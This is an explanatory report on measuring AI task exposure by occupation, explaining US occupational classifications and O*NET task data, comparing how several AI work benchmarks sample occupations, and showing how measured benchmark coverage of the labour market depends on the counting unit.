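# Measuring AI Task Exposure by Occupation: What Benchmark Coverage Can and Cannot Show

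## What are occupational categories, task lists and exposure scores?

AI task exposure is an estimate of how much artificial intelligence could affect, or is already involved in, the tasks of an occupation. Researchers usually express it as an exposure score, a single number for each occupation that they build from judgements about its individual tasks. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a grading method, that developers and evaluators use to compare AI systems. Benchmark makers increasingly want to test real jobs, and many of them choose and label their test items using the same government lists of occupations and duties that exposure researchers use. For example, Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of more than a thousand tasks from professional practice. To organise it, Sun, Han and colleagues sorted occupations from the US federal lists into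 13 industry groups and dropped sectors whose core work is not meaningfully digital.

Those lists are American, and so are most of the data researchers attach to them. Other countries have their own classifications, so applying a result to another country takes a crosswalk, a table that converts the codes of one classification into those of another.

### How the US government sorts jobs

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) covers all work that people do for pay or profit. The current edition, from 2018, has four levels, with 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations. Researchers often call the major groups, such as Legal or Management, job families. An occupational category can be at any of these levels, so readers need to know which level a percentage for "legal work" refers to in order to interpret it.

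*Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems* (Beckhusen, 2020) explains how the six-digit codes show each occupation's place in the hierarchy. In the code for lawyers, 23-1011, the 23 stands for the Legal family, and the next digit marks the minor group "Lawyers, Judges, and Related Workers". The fourth and fifth digits mark a broad occupation that includes lawyers and judicial law clerks, and the last digit marks lawyers themselves. In the 2000 edition, that broad occupation contained only lawyers (archived government page *23-1011 Lawyers*, 2001).

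The SOC classifies occupations mainly by the work people do and only sometimes by education or training. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation* explains that job families group people who work together, whatever their skill level. Doctors, nurses and health technicians therefore share a family, and first-line supervisors are in the same family as the workers they supervise. There are exceptions, such as legal secretaries, who work with lawyers but belong to the Office and Administrative Support family. An average for the Legal family therefore combines lawyers with paralegals but excludes legal secretaries.

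Jobs that fit no named occupation go into residual categories with "All Other" in the title, such as "Legal Support Workers, All Other". Workers in these categories share no common job description.

### What O*NET adds

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, keeps the 867 SOC occupations and adds more specific ones under some of them. Chief sustainability officers, for example, have their own entry under the SOC occupation of chief executives. The current taxonomy has 1,016 titles, according to O*NET. Lawyers have no more specific entries, so a public defender, a patent attorney and a mergers specialist all share one description.

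O*NET has data for only 923 of the 1,016 titles. The other 93 are military occupations or "All Other" groups, which have a code and a title but no list of tasks. This is why papers on AI differ in how many occupations they count. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks with professional experts, counts 923 occupations in 22 job families. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), counts 1,016 in 23 families because it includes the military family. The choice of denominator changes results slightly. Mercor finds benchmark coverage in 208 occupations, which is 22.5% of 923 but 20.5% of 1,016.

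A task statement is one line in O*NET describing a duty. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 of them as of release 31.0 in August 2026. The count changes slightly between releases. It was 18,796 as of release 30.1, and Mercor uses 18,797. These differences hardly matter, but older work can differ more because the taxonomy itself has changed. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, extracted 20,024 task observations for 974 occupations from the 2018 release.

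West Virginia University's *Example Career* reproduces all 22 task statements for lawyers. They include "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses", "Negotiate settlements of civil disputes" and "Supervise legal assistants". Others cover drafting documents, selecting jurors, searching public records and helping to write legislation. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so the database lists a paralegal's drafting separately from a lawyer's, even when the document is the same.

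O*NET also labels most task statements as core or supplemental. A core task has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. A task that falls below either threshold is supplemental. In release 29.1, drafting legal documents was a core task for lawyers, while presenting cases to judges and juries was supplemental, presumably because many lawyers never try a case.

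### Where the numbers of workers and their pay come from

O*NET describes work but does not count workers, so researchers mostly take employment counts from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an employer survey that the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs with the states. According to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the May 2025 estimates cover about 830 nonmilitary occupational categories and use a sample of about 1.1 million establishments, contacted in six rounds over three years. Researchers can use SOC codes to join these estimates to O*NET fairly directly, although some categories do not match one to one and need separate rules.

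An occupation's wage bill, a common measure of its economic size, is its employment multiplied by average pay. Mercor uses the mean wage, while Wang and colleagues use the median salary. The median gives a smaller total in occupations such as law, where a minority earns far more than the rest.

The employer survey also omits the self-employed and the owners and partners of unincorporated firms. This omission is minor for many occupations but not for lawyers, because it leaves solo practitioners and partners in unincorporated law firms out of the count and their earnings out of the wage bill.

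Household surveys such as the Census Bureau's American Community Survey do reach these people, because they question workers directly, but they use broader occupational categories. Respondents describe their jobs in their own words, software codes most of the answers, and clerks code the rest. The code list has 570 entries, compared with the SOC's 867 detailed occupations. Beckhusen writes that occupations are usually combined because too few people work in them. All postsecondary teachers share a single code, so the data don't distinguish a law professor from a chemistry professor. In the public files for individual respondents, the Census Bureau also protects privacy by combining any code that represents fewer than 10,000 people nationally with a similar one. A researcher who joins detailed exposure scores to household data must first average the scores of occupations that share a code,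 which loses some of the detail.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about AI and jobs comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. The table lists five different questions about one duty from the lawyers' list, "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents".

| Quantity | Question about the duty | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do benchmarks contain tasks that match it? | A matching of benchmark tasks to task statements |
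| Performance | Did the AI system's documents meet the standard? | Benchmark scores |
| Exposure | Could AI affect how lawyers do it? | Ratings of the task by people or models; in some measures, records of use |
| Adoption | Do lawyers use AI for it? | Surveys and usage records |
| Labour-market effect | Has AI changed the number of lawyers or their pay? | Employment and pay data, with a comparison that isolates AI |

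Coverage depends only on what the test contains, so a benchmark with contract-drafting items would still cover that duty if every AI system failed all of them. Researchers also choose how many examples a task needs to count as covered. Mercor counts a task statement as covered when a language model has matched at least five benchmark prompts to it. Wang and colleagues arrange job families, occupations and tasks as a tree and calculate the percentage of distinct paths that benchmark examples reach, without a minimum of five.

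A performance score depends on the grading rule. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes APEX-1, a benchmark whose 400 tasks come from four jobs, including associate at a large law firm. Experts write a list of criteria for each task, a language model grades the answer on each criterion, and the reported score is the mean across tasks. Epoch AI explains that in the later APEX-Agents, a system passes a task only if it meets every criterion. If a contract meets three criteria out of four, it could earn about 75% under the first rule but would fail under the second. Both rules are defensible, since a lease with one bad clause may be worthless or may need only ten minutes of a lawyer's time, but the two percentages measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

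An exposure score can be produced without testing AI. In the simplest version, a rater goes through the 22 statements for lawyers, marks those that AI could affect, and reports the share. Eleven marks would make lawyers 50% exposed. Actual formulas are more elaborate and differ from one another. The effect being scored may be replacement or assistance; the O*NET programme's review of such methods covers AI's potential both to automate job performance and to augment what people do. Benchmark coverage can differ greatly between occupations with similar exposure, such as lawyers, legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor finds that its 29 benchmarks heavily cover the lawyers' exposed tasks but hardly touch those of the other two. Legal secretaries' exposure scores therefore indicate that AI could affect their work, but there is almost no test of whether it can do that work.

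Adoption also depends on people and firms. A law firm might forbid the use of a system that drafts excellent leases because of client confidentiality, or lawyers might rely daily on a system that does badly in tests because they check its output anyway. Neither a benchmark score nor a rater's judgement can show whether lawyers are using a system.

The effect on jobs and pay is even more indirect. If AI makes contracts cheaper, clients may order more of them, so demand for lawyers could rise or fall. A fall in employment might equally come from a slump in mergers rather than from AI. The employer survey also uses three years of responses to estimate which occupations firms employ, so a sharp change in hiring over the last few months would be diluted in the published estimates.

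### What O*NET leaves out of a job

All of these measures except the last usually use O*NET's description of work, so they have the same gaps. The entry for lawyers suggests that O*NET's task statements are better read as examples than as the comprehensive list Mercor says O*NET attempts. No statement covers winning new clients or recording billable hours, unless both count as part of "Perform administrative and management functions related to the practice of law". Release 28 listed environmental law as a supplemental task, but the current 22 statements do not mention it, although lawyers still practise it.

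The statements also differ in how much work they cover. Four of the 22 deal with representing clients in court or presenting a case there, while a single statement covers drafting wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. A score that weights every statement equally would count court work as 18% of a lawyer's job and all of that drafting as less than 5%. Those shares would be badly wrong for a lawyer who drafts contracts all week and never goes to court. The list describes the whole occupation, and probably no individual lawyer does everything on it.

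O*NET updates its task data slowly compared with the pace of AI development. It had four releases between December 2025 and August 2026, but according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), only the August one added new task ratings from workers and occupational experts. That release updated the ratings for 208 of the 912 occupations that have them, so updating them all would take between four and five releases of that size. It also added or revised "emerging tasks", O*NET's record of new duties, for 49 occupations. Some task wording has changed little in decades. *Lawyers*, a web page that preserves an O*NET entry from before the database adopted SOC codes, uses phrases close to the current ones for advising clients on business matters and summarising cases to a judge or jury.

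Slow revision would do little harm if the work itself were equally stable, but that is hard to check from the text because a new sentence may describe an old duty. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon judge "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items" to be the same underlying activity, although a standard computer measure of similarity in meaning scores the pair below 0.6. Anyone who compares two editions by wording alone will therefore mistake some reworded tasks for new ones.

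O*NET does not directly measure the time workers spend on each task, which is its most awkward limitation for measuring AI's reach. It rates a task's importance, relevance and frequency, but frequency is a poor guide to hours. A lawyer who searches public records for five minutes every working day spends about 20 hours a year on it, while two trials of two weeks each take 160 hours but would be rated as infrequent. To estimate the share of Americans' working hours that benchmarks cover, Mercor therefore had to use a language model's estimates of each task's share of working time.

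## How do benchmark makers choose which occupations to test?

No benchmark tests every occupation in O*NET, so benchmark makers must choose which kinds of work to sample. They sample from a population, the full set of jobs, tasks or projects they could have picked, and a score describes only that population. One benchmark might start from the best-paid office jobs and another from freelance projects, and their results can differ widely without either being wrong. Makers also exclude some work for practical reasons, and these exclusions sometimes shape the sample more than the starting population does.

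### Selection by wage bill

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built around the occupations with the most total pay. The researchers first selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) down to information (5.4%). Together, these sectors make up about three-quarters of GDP. They do not include construction or education, so the benchmark has no electricians or schoolteachers.

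The employer survey gave 831 detailed occupations, or 761 without the "All Other" groups. Patwardhan and colleagues placed each occupation in the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, then ranked the occupations in each sector by wage bill. From each sector, they took the five highest-ranked occupations that counted as predominantly digital. Retail had only four, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Because the employer survey omits the self-employed, the ranking understates occupations such as real estate brokers.

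Each occupation is assigned to the one sector that employs the most people in it. General and operations managers work in every industry, but their whole national wage bill of $477 billion counts as retail because retail employs more of them than any other sector. The quota of five occupations per sector also lets in some small ones. Concierges qualify through real estate with a wage bill of $1.8 billion, and private detectives through retail with $2.4 billion. In professional services, fifth place went to project management specialists with $109 billion, so an occupation with about 60 times the wage bill of concierges could have been left out. The 44 occupations are therefore the largest digital occupations within each of nine sectors, rather than the 44 largest in the country.

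The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each O*NET task with the name of its occupation and had it label the task digital or non-digital. They counted an occupation as "predominantly digital", and kept it, if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its weighted total. To weight each task, they divided its O*NET ratings for importance, frequency and relevance by their maximums (5, 7 and 100) and averaged the three results. They then divided that average by the sum of the averages for all tasks in the occupation.

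Suppose a job has two tasks, writing reports and moving boxes. Writing reports has an importance of 4, a frequency of 4.9 and a relevance of 90. These become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.8. Moving boxes has ratings of 2, 2.1 and 50, which average 0.4 after the same conversion. Report writing then has 0.8 out of 1.2, or 67%, of the weight, so the job counts as digital although only one of its two tasks is. O*NET had no ratings for 32 occupations, including software developers, who have one of the largest wage bills in the sample. For these occupations, the researchers weighted tasks by how often they appeared in the occupation's entries.

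The resulting definition of digital work is broad. It includes registered nurses, whose wages total $323 billion, as well as recreation workers and first-line supervisors of police. Patwardhan and colleagues compared their measure with an older one by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work, as expected. But this correlation could hold across hundreds of occupations even if GPT-4o had mislabelled many nursing tasks, so it is weak evidence that any single occupation belongs in the sample.

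GDPval tests only part of the work in each occupation it includes. It leaves out physical tasks and those that need extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. For nurses, this excludes most bedside work and leaves paperwork, which is part of the job but not typical of a shift.

Each occupation has 30 tasks, five of them public, for a total of 1,320 tasks and 220 public ones. Lawyers get as many tasks as concierges, although their total wages are about 76 times as large. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, based the tasks on their own work. They matched them to O*NET task statements to cover different parts of the job. Applicants were screened for a record of recognition, promotion and management, and fewer than 10% were accepted. The experts' former employers include the law firms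 Kirkland & Ellis and White & Case. Much of the legal work that such experts would submit might be unfamiliar to a solo practitioner who handles divorces and wills.

### Selection by kind of work

Agents' Last Exam also starts from the federal lists, but Sun and colleagues selected occupations by type of work rather than ranking by economic size. They wanted work that depends on expertise, can be checked objectively and yields a main product made on a computer. They had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judge whether each of the 1,016 O*NET titles included such work, based on the title's description, task statements, work activities and technology examples. After they combined O*NET's more specific titles under their shared SOC codes, 117 codes remained, about 13% of the SOC's detailed occupations.

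The benchmark's categories are 51 "subdomains", which Sun and colleagues formed by grouping the 117 codes by field, method and type of product. Language models and human experts helped settle borderline cases. An occupation can belong to several subdomains if its work falls into separable parts. A subdomain can also draw on many occupations, as the one for manufacturing and industrial operations does by combining the work of process planners, machining programmers, controls engineers and quality engineers. The researchers then used research plans from bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health to add four subdomains for newer digital work that the 2018 SOC does not describe, bringing the total to 55. These additions make the benchmark more up to date, but they have no occupation codes and so no official figures for employment or pay.

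Sun and colleagues recruited specialists through an advisory committee and asked them to upload past projects that had taken days or weeks. Each project had to reflect real practice, including the software professionals would use, and be a complete piece of work. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of a race was acceptable because it needs tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching. The output also had to be checkable. "Design an RPG game with monsters" did not qualify because there is no right answer to compare with, but reproducing an existing game did, since a script can compare the maps and characters with the original.

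The rule about checking probably has the largest effect on which work is included. A task with one correct spreadsheet fits easily, but advice on whether to settle a lawsuit does not, because two good lawyers could disagree and both be right. Reviewers sent back proposals whose only grading method was to ask a model whether the result looked correct, and engineers had to find something more objective to measure. This makes scores more reproducible, but it excludes some work that clients pay for because it takes judgement.

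The collection held 1,490 task instances in June 2026, of which 960 came from outside submissions and 530 from commissions. About 150 were public, and 323 were still awaiting quality control. An instance is one runnable case, and several can come from the same workflow. One machining workflow has 18 instances that differ only in the workpiece. Subdomains average 27 instances each, but the numbers vary with what experts submitted. Sun and colleagues guarantee some breadth in the public set with a tier of 55 tasks, one for each subdomain. Many of the named contributors list a university affiliation, so the projects may lean towards research and engineering more than the taxonomy suggests.

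### Selection by what clients buy

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) turned to Upwork, an online freelance marketplace that sorts its jobs into 64 categories, instead of a government classification. They wanted complete projects that somebody had paid for, and they found O*NET better suited to long-term occupations than to freelance work.

The researchers first removed 21 categories that did not suit a standardised test. For example, local photography needs a person on site, search engine optimisation takes weeks to show results, and back-end software development is hard to inspect in the web-based viewer that the graders used. For each of the remaining 43 categories, the researchers posted a job advertisement and bought samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects, then discarded those that required contact with other people,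 used file formats the viewer could not open or had other problems. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, averaging about ten per category, and only ten of the projects are public.

Not all of them came through Upwork's categories. Mazeika and colleagues count 207 from the job advertisements, 7 from custom commissions and categories outside Upwork's list, and 33 from work that they found elsewhere online and got permission to use. (These add up to 247, slightly more than the final set, perhaps because of later removals.)

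Mazeika and colleagues report that their projects match a random sample of Upwork jobs in length. The projects took the people who made them 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. By comparison, the median GDPval task takes four hours. The sample is less representative by type of work, since 41 of Upwork's 64 categories have no projects in the final set. Some of those categories may be small, so the missing share of actual freelance work could be lower than that fraction implies. Tutoring and project management are excluded by design, because tutoring requires a client and project management requires a team.

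Freelancers chose which past projects to sell to the researchers, for an average of $41 each, and needed authorisation to share them. Confidential work for companies is therefore likely to be scarce. The results are also hard to place in the wider labour market because Upwork's categories have no SOC codes. Attaching US employment or pay to the 23 categories would first require building a crosswalk.

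### Selection by what workers want to hand over

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) chooses work based on which duties workers would like to give away. Its source is WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the O*NET duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take over each one. Li, Feng and colleagues object to choosing work by its economic value because they think this frames AI as a replacement for workers.

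Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3, the middle of the scale, and ranked them by wage bill using the same federal data as GDPval. Wages therefore still play a large part in the selection, despite the benchmark's stated purpose. The final 35 occupations come from ten job families and include lawyers, customer service representatives, petroleum engineers and emergency dispatchers. Individual duties then needed their own ratings above 3 and had to be digital, gradable and possible to supply with suitable files.

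Asking workers what they want to delegate changes which duties a benchmark tests within a job, as well as which jobs it tests. Both GDPval and JobBench include reporters. Li and colleagues describe a GDPval task in which the AI system edits a story from a ready-made packet of sources. In the survey, reporters most wanted to delegate checking reference materials for facts, so JobBench has a task in which the system compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, finds where levels exceeded the limits and identifies the communities at risk. A system that does well on one of these plausible journalism tasks could still do poorly on the other.

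The benchmark has 130 tasks, half in a main set and half in an easier set, with only three to five per occupation. Lawyers, the only occupation from the Legal family, have one main task and two easy ones. With so few tasks, an occupation's result depends heavily on which duty the researchers happened to pick.

The last quality check introduces a less obvious bias. Li and colleagues ran several AI agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents together could satisfy more than 90% of its grading items. This is a sensible way to catch broken criteria, since an item that no agent can pass may be wrong, but it also catches sound criteria that are too hard for current systems. JobBench therefore samples delegable work that the agents available in early 2026 could mostly do between them, rather than everything workers want to hand over. Li and colleagues describe its scope as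 US-centred, digital and document-heavy.

### Sampling tasks instead of occupations

All the designs described so far exclude whole occupations or categories before anyone writes a task. A waiter's job is mostly physical, so it would probably fail GDPval's 60% rule, and the written parts of the job would be excluded too. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the MIT FutureTech research group avoid this by sampling O*NET's task statements directly.

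One study started with all 18,786 task statements in release 29.2 of O*NET. It used GPT-4 to estimate whether help from a language model could save at least 10% of the time each task takes, and 11,768 statements (62.6%) passed. The pass rate ranged from 18% to 94% across job families. For each remaining statement, GPT-5 generated six scenarios of roughly 150 words or less. Each scenario had to represent a meaningful part of the original task, supply all the information needed and be answerable in text alone. If one failed, the model tried again, up to ten times. Only 232 statements dropped out at this stage, which left 11,536.

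The waiter's job does appear here. One statement is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes". In its scenario, a restaurant's payment system has gone down, and the server has to write three separate bills for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount and different tax rates for food and alcohol. A benchmark that began with well-paid digital occupations would probably not include this task.

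Mertens and colleagues planned to evaluate two scenarios for each statement, with answers from five language models per scenario. They used Prolific, a website for research participants, to recruit raters who lived in the US and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. A rater could reject a scenario as unrealistic or unrepresentative and get another one, so workers had some control over which model-written scenarios represented their job.

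By March 2026, Mertens and colleagues had 17,205 usable ratings. At five ratings per scenario, that is about 3,400 scenarios, compared with roughly 23,000 planned. The ratings were also spread unevenly across job families. Computer and Mathematical had 1,955 ratings, Legal had 250 (about 50 scenarios), and Farming, Fishing, and Forestry had 40 (eight scenarios). Raters chose their task from a list for their occupation, so they may have favoured tasks that were familiar or quick to judge.

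Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their sample over-represents white-collar work and under-represents occupations that require postgraduate education. Its median wage is $29 an hour, compared with $33 in the target population. They suspect that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate, which would make their success rates too high. Their target population was the broadest of any design here, but recruiting raters narrowed the sample.

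### Work that the test format rules out

*Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) shows most clearly how much work a test format can exclude, because it reports how many tasks were lost at each step. The study had language models write and grade practical exams for work tasks, starting with 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in three job families: Business and Financial Operations, Computer and Mathematical, and Management. These are mostly desk jobs, so one might expect a computer-based exam to suit most of the tasks.

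Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which tools and materials were absolutely necessary for each task. Tools included web browsers and spreadsheet programs, and materials were the files that an exam would have to provide. The study allowed no tools, and only 225 tasks (11%) required none. The researchers then removed tasks that needed images or other materials beyond text and data, as well as any that the model rated impossible to do remotely or to examine in practice. That left 149 tasks, or 7.2%.

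The share of testable tasks was highest in Business and Financial Operations, at 9.8%, followed by Management at 6.9%. It was lowest in Computer and Mathematical occupations, at 3.9%, even though their work is the most thoroughly digital. This is largely because so many of their tasks require the candidate to run code, which the ban on tools rules out. The result would be quite different for a benchmark that lets the AI system use a computer.

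Not all of the 149 tasks led to valid exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote exams that passed the automatic checks for 83% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78%, and OpenAI's o3 for only 16%. The researchers had developed their procedure with Claude, which probably raised its pass rate. Only 13 tasks had a valid exam from all three models.

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler and the MIT FutureTech survey by Mertens and colleagues both required self-contained tasks with answers in text. Mertens and colleagues kept 61% of all O*NET task statements, while del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler kept 7% of core tasks in three office-heavy job families. The main reason for the gap is probably that del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler dropped tasks that fitted badly, whereas Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite them to fit.

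One of their scenarios comes from the statement "Create project status presentations for delivery to customers or project personnel". It asks for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but the models could reply only with text of up to 700 words. A good reply might contain everything the slides should say, but it would leave out the layout and the charts. It would also leave out the work of pulling figures from the company's systems, because the scenario supplies those figures.

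Dropping tasks leaves a small and rather strange sample, while rewriting them keeps the breadth but tests a reduced version of the work. Rewriting is riskier when the goal is to measure how much of an occupation a benchmark represents, because a task keeps its O*NET label however much of the original duty has been removed, and a count of labels would not show the loss.

Another weakness is that a language model did the initial screening in four of these six designs, and none of the models involved is current. This matters little for GDPval, where GPT-4o only classified tasks as digital or not. It matters more for the 10% time-saving screen, because GPT-4 was in effect predicting what language models could help with, and some of the 7,018 statements it rejected might pass today. Human reviewers checked much of what came later, but they mostly saw tasks that a model had already selected.

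All of the samples include little conversation with other people. O*NET lists "Negotiate settlements of civil disputes" as a task for lawyers, but GDPval excludes communication between people, the Remote Labor Index excludes contact with clients, and JobBench does not represent real-time collaboration. In the MIT FutureTech survey, a negotiation could appear only as a written exercise, with no other party to respond to offers.

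The table compares the six designs. Averages per category are approximate where the numbers are uneven.

| Design | Starting population | Main exclusions | Sample | Tasks per category | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | US occupations in sectors above 5% of GDP | Occupations less than 60% digital; physical tasks; communication; proprietary software | 44 occupations, 1,320 tasks (220 public) | 30 per occupation (5 public) | High wage bill, digital |
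| Agents' Last Exam | 1,016 O*NET titles, plus newer digital fields | Work without a digital, checkable product; small single actions | 55 subdomains, 1,490 task instances (about 150 public) | About 27 per subdomain, uneven | Digital, checkable, long projects |
| Remote Labor Index | 64 Upwork categories, plus some other online work | Physical work; client contact; teamwork; files that graders cannot view | 23 categories, 240 projects (10 public) | About 10 per category | Freelance, self-contained |
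| JobBench | Occupations in a survey of US workers | Low wish to delegate; duties that are not digital or gradable | 35 occupations, 130 tasks | 3 to 5 per occupation | Wanted by workers, high wage bill, document-heavy |
| MIT FutureTech survey | 18,786 O*NET task statements | Time savings under 10%; answers that need more than text | 11,536 statements planned; 17,205 ratings by March 2026 | Two scenarios per statement planned; 8 to about 390 per job family so far | Text-based, white-collar |
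| Text-only exams | 2,058 core tasks in three job families | Any need for tools, images or presence on site | 149 tasks | 21 to 68 per job family | Solvable with text and data alone |

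## How much of the labour market do benchmarks cover?

Few benchmarks come with occupation codes. GDPval's experts matched their tasks to O*NET, but SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing bugs in open-source Python projects, have no occupation labels. To add up coverage across many benchmarks, researchers have to match each task to occupations. They use language models for most of this work because there are tens of thousands of tasks.

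### How a language model assigns tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, benchmark tasks together with a list of occupational categories, and it returned every category that fit each task. They used two lists from O*NET. One was its tree of job families, occupations and task statements. The other was its 41 general work activities, such as "Getting Information", which are shared across occupations. The researchers call these activities skills.

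Allowing several labels makes sense because a request to draft a lease could come from a lawyer, a paralegal or a property manager. In this sample, 77% of tasks matched more than one job family. GPT-5 found no suitable place in the tree for 8% of tasks. Other tasks had a place but were hard to classify. "Build a music recommendation system", for example, could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because it requires programming.

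Wang and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of their human check, both showing agreement of about 90%. In the main text, two annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of job-family labels and 89.3% of skill labels for 90 sampled tasks. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, probably several hundred in total, and the model's labels matched their judgement 92% and 93% of the time.

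That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy a little. The students graded labels that the model had already chosen, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. The result measures how often a label is defensible, but a person who hadn't seen the model's label might have picked the same one less often. The check is also too small to test rare categories. Legal work makes up 0.3% of the labels, so a sample of 90 tasks probably contains at most one legal task.

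*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 30 agent benchmarks with 11,891 tasks. The researchers assigned tasks to occupations by a vote among three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which independently classified tasks using the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). At least two models agreed on 88.3% of the 4,311 tasks that all three rated. A stronger Anthropic model decided the classification of the remaining tasks, about 500. For some benchmarks, including SWE-bench, the researchers skipped the vote and assigned every task to computer occupations.

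Unlike the 90% in the human check, the 88.3% in Messier measures only agreement between models, which can agree on a wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same company.

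*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test with a similar result across companies. On 46 questions from GPQA, a difficult science exam, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got the same six questions wrong. When models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to give it with high confidence.

The same problem probably affects occupational labels, although they often lack the answer key that exam questions have. If every model associates contracts with lawyers, all three will assign lawyers a task that a paralegal would normally do, and the vote will be unanimous. In Messier, two of the three voting models and the referee also come from the same company, which makes the vote a somewhat weaker check than it looks.

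### What 43 benchmarks contain

Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks in which an AI system acts step by step in an interactive environment and at least some tasks resemble work. Most involve programming, websites or office software, and two involve physical work. Together they contain 72,342 tasks, but three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) supply 49,104 of them, or 68%.

Many of those tasks are near-duplicates, so the researchers labelled only 10,288. They sampled each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. To test this stopping rule, they reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the order made little difference. The test used only the sampled tasks, so a rare occupation could have gone unnoticed in the other 86%.

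The great majority of the labels are in the Computer and Mathematical family, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the labels, Architecture and Engineering 0.7%, and Legal 0.3%. (These shares are out of 19,179, almost twice the number of tasks labelled, presumably because a task with two labels counts twice.) Management's low share is harder to justify than that of Legal, which is a small family. Management employs many people, pays well and, by the researchers' estimate, is 88% digital work, compared with 70% for Legal and 71% for Architecture and Engineering.

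Wang and colleagues think that benchmark makers choose tasks that are convenient to test. Programming tasks are easy to specify, and software can check the answers automatically. This explanation fits what benchmark makers say they exclude.

*AI Agents for Human Work*, the project's website, states the finding more dramatically, saying that benchmarks focus on programming while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. That figure is 100% minus programming's 7.6% share of employment. It is not the share of employment that benchmarks miss, because they also include some tasks from other occupational families.

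The figures for skills need similar caution. The two skills that benchmarks test most are getting information and working with computers. The paper says they account for less than 5% of employment together, though its separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. It divides all employment among 41 activities according to their importance in each job, so the average activity gets only 2.4%, and these two are at or slightly above average. The more important gap is in interacting with other people, which matters in most jobs but hardly appears in the benchmarks.

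The main result is that the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the "domain taxonomy", a tree of 23 job families, 743 occupations and 5,806 task statements that involve computer use. The published formula counts distinct paths through this tree, though a reader could easily take the result to mean that benchmarks reach more than half of all computer-based tasks.

The paper's coverage figure appears to count job families, which makes it a coarse measure. Every benchmark's domain score is a multiple of 1/23: 4.3% is one family, 8.7% is two, and 13.0% is three. The total of 56.5% is 13 divided by 23. The formula has no minimum number of tasks, so a single task labelled Legal would be enough to count the whole family as covered, including judges and court reporters.

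The 85.4% figure for skills works the same way and equals 35 of the 41 activities. It is higher partly because the labels are very general. Almost any benchmark task, for example, involves getting information of some kind.

### How the unit changes the answer

Mercor's October 2026 map of 29 benchmarks shows how much measured coverage depends on whether one counts task statements, occupations or occupation families. Mercor treats a task statement as covered if at least five prompts match it, and one prompt can match several statements. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its task statements is covered, and a family if at least one of its occupations is.

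| Unit | Covered | Share | What is enough to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job families | 16 of 22 | 73% | One covered occupation |
| Occupations | 208 of 923 | 22.5% | One covered task statement |
| Task statements | 924 of 18,797 | 4.9% | Five matching prompts |
| Working hours | Estimated | About 10% | Time spent on covered statements |

All four shares describe the same benchmarks. The share drops steeply from families to statements because benchmarks usually cover few of the statements in a covered occupation. The 208 occupations have 4.4 covered statements each on average, while a typical O*NET occupation has about 20 statements in total.

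Coverage also varies widely between families. Benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations and 5 of 7 legal ones, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. They cover 10 of 14 in community and social service, which is surprisingly high given how much of that work consists of talking to people, but a single well-tested paperwork task would be enough for a counsellor to count as covered. In ten families that mostly do physical or in-person work, such as construction and food preparation, benchmarks cover 15 of 382 occupations in total.

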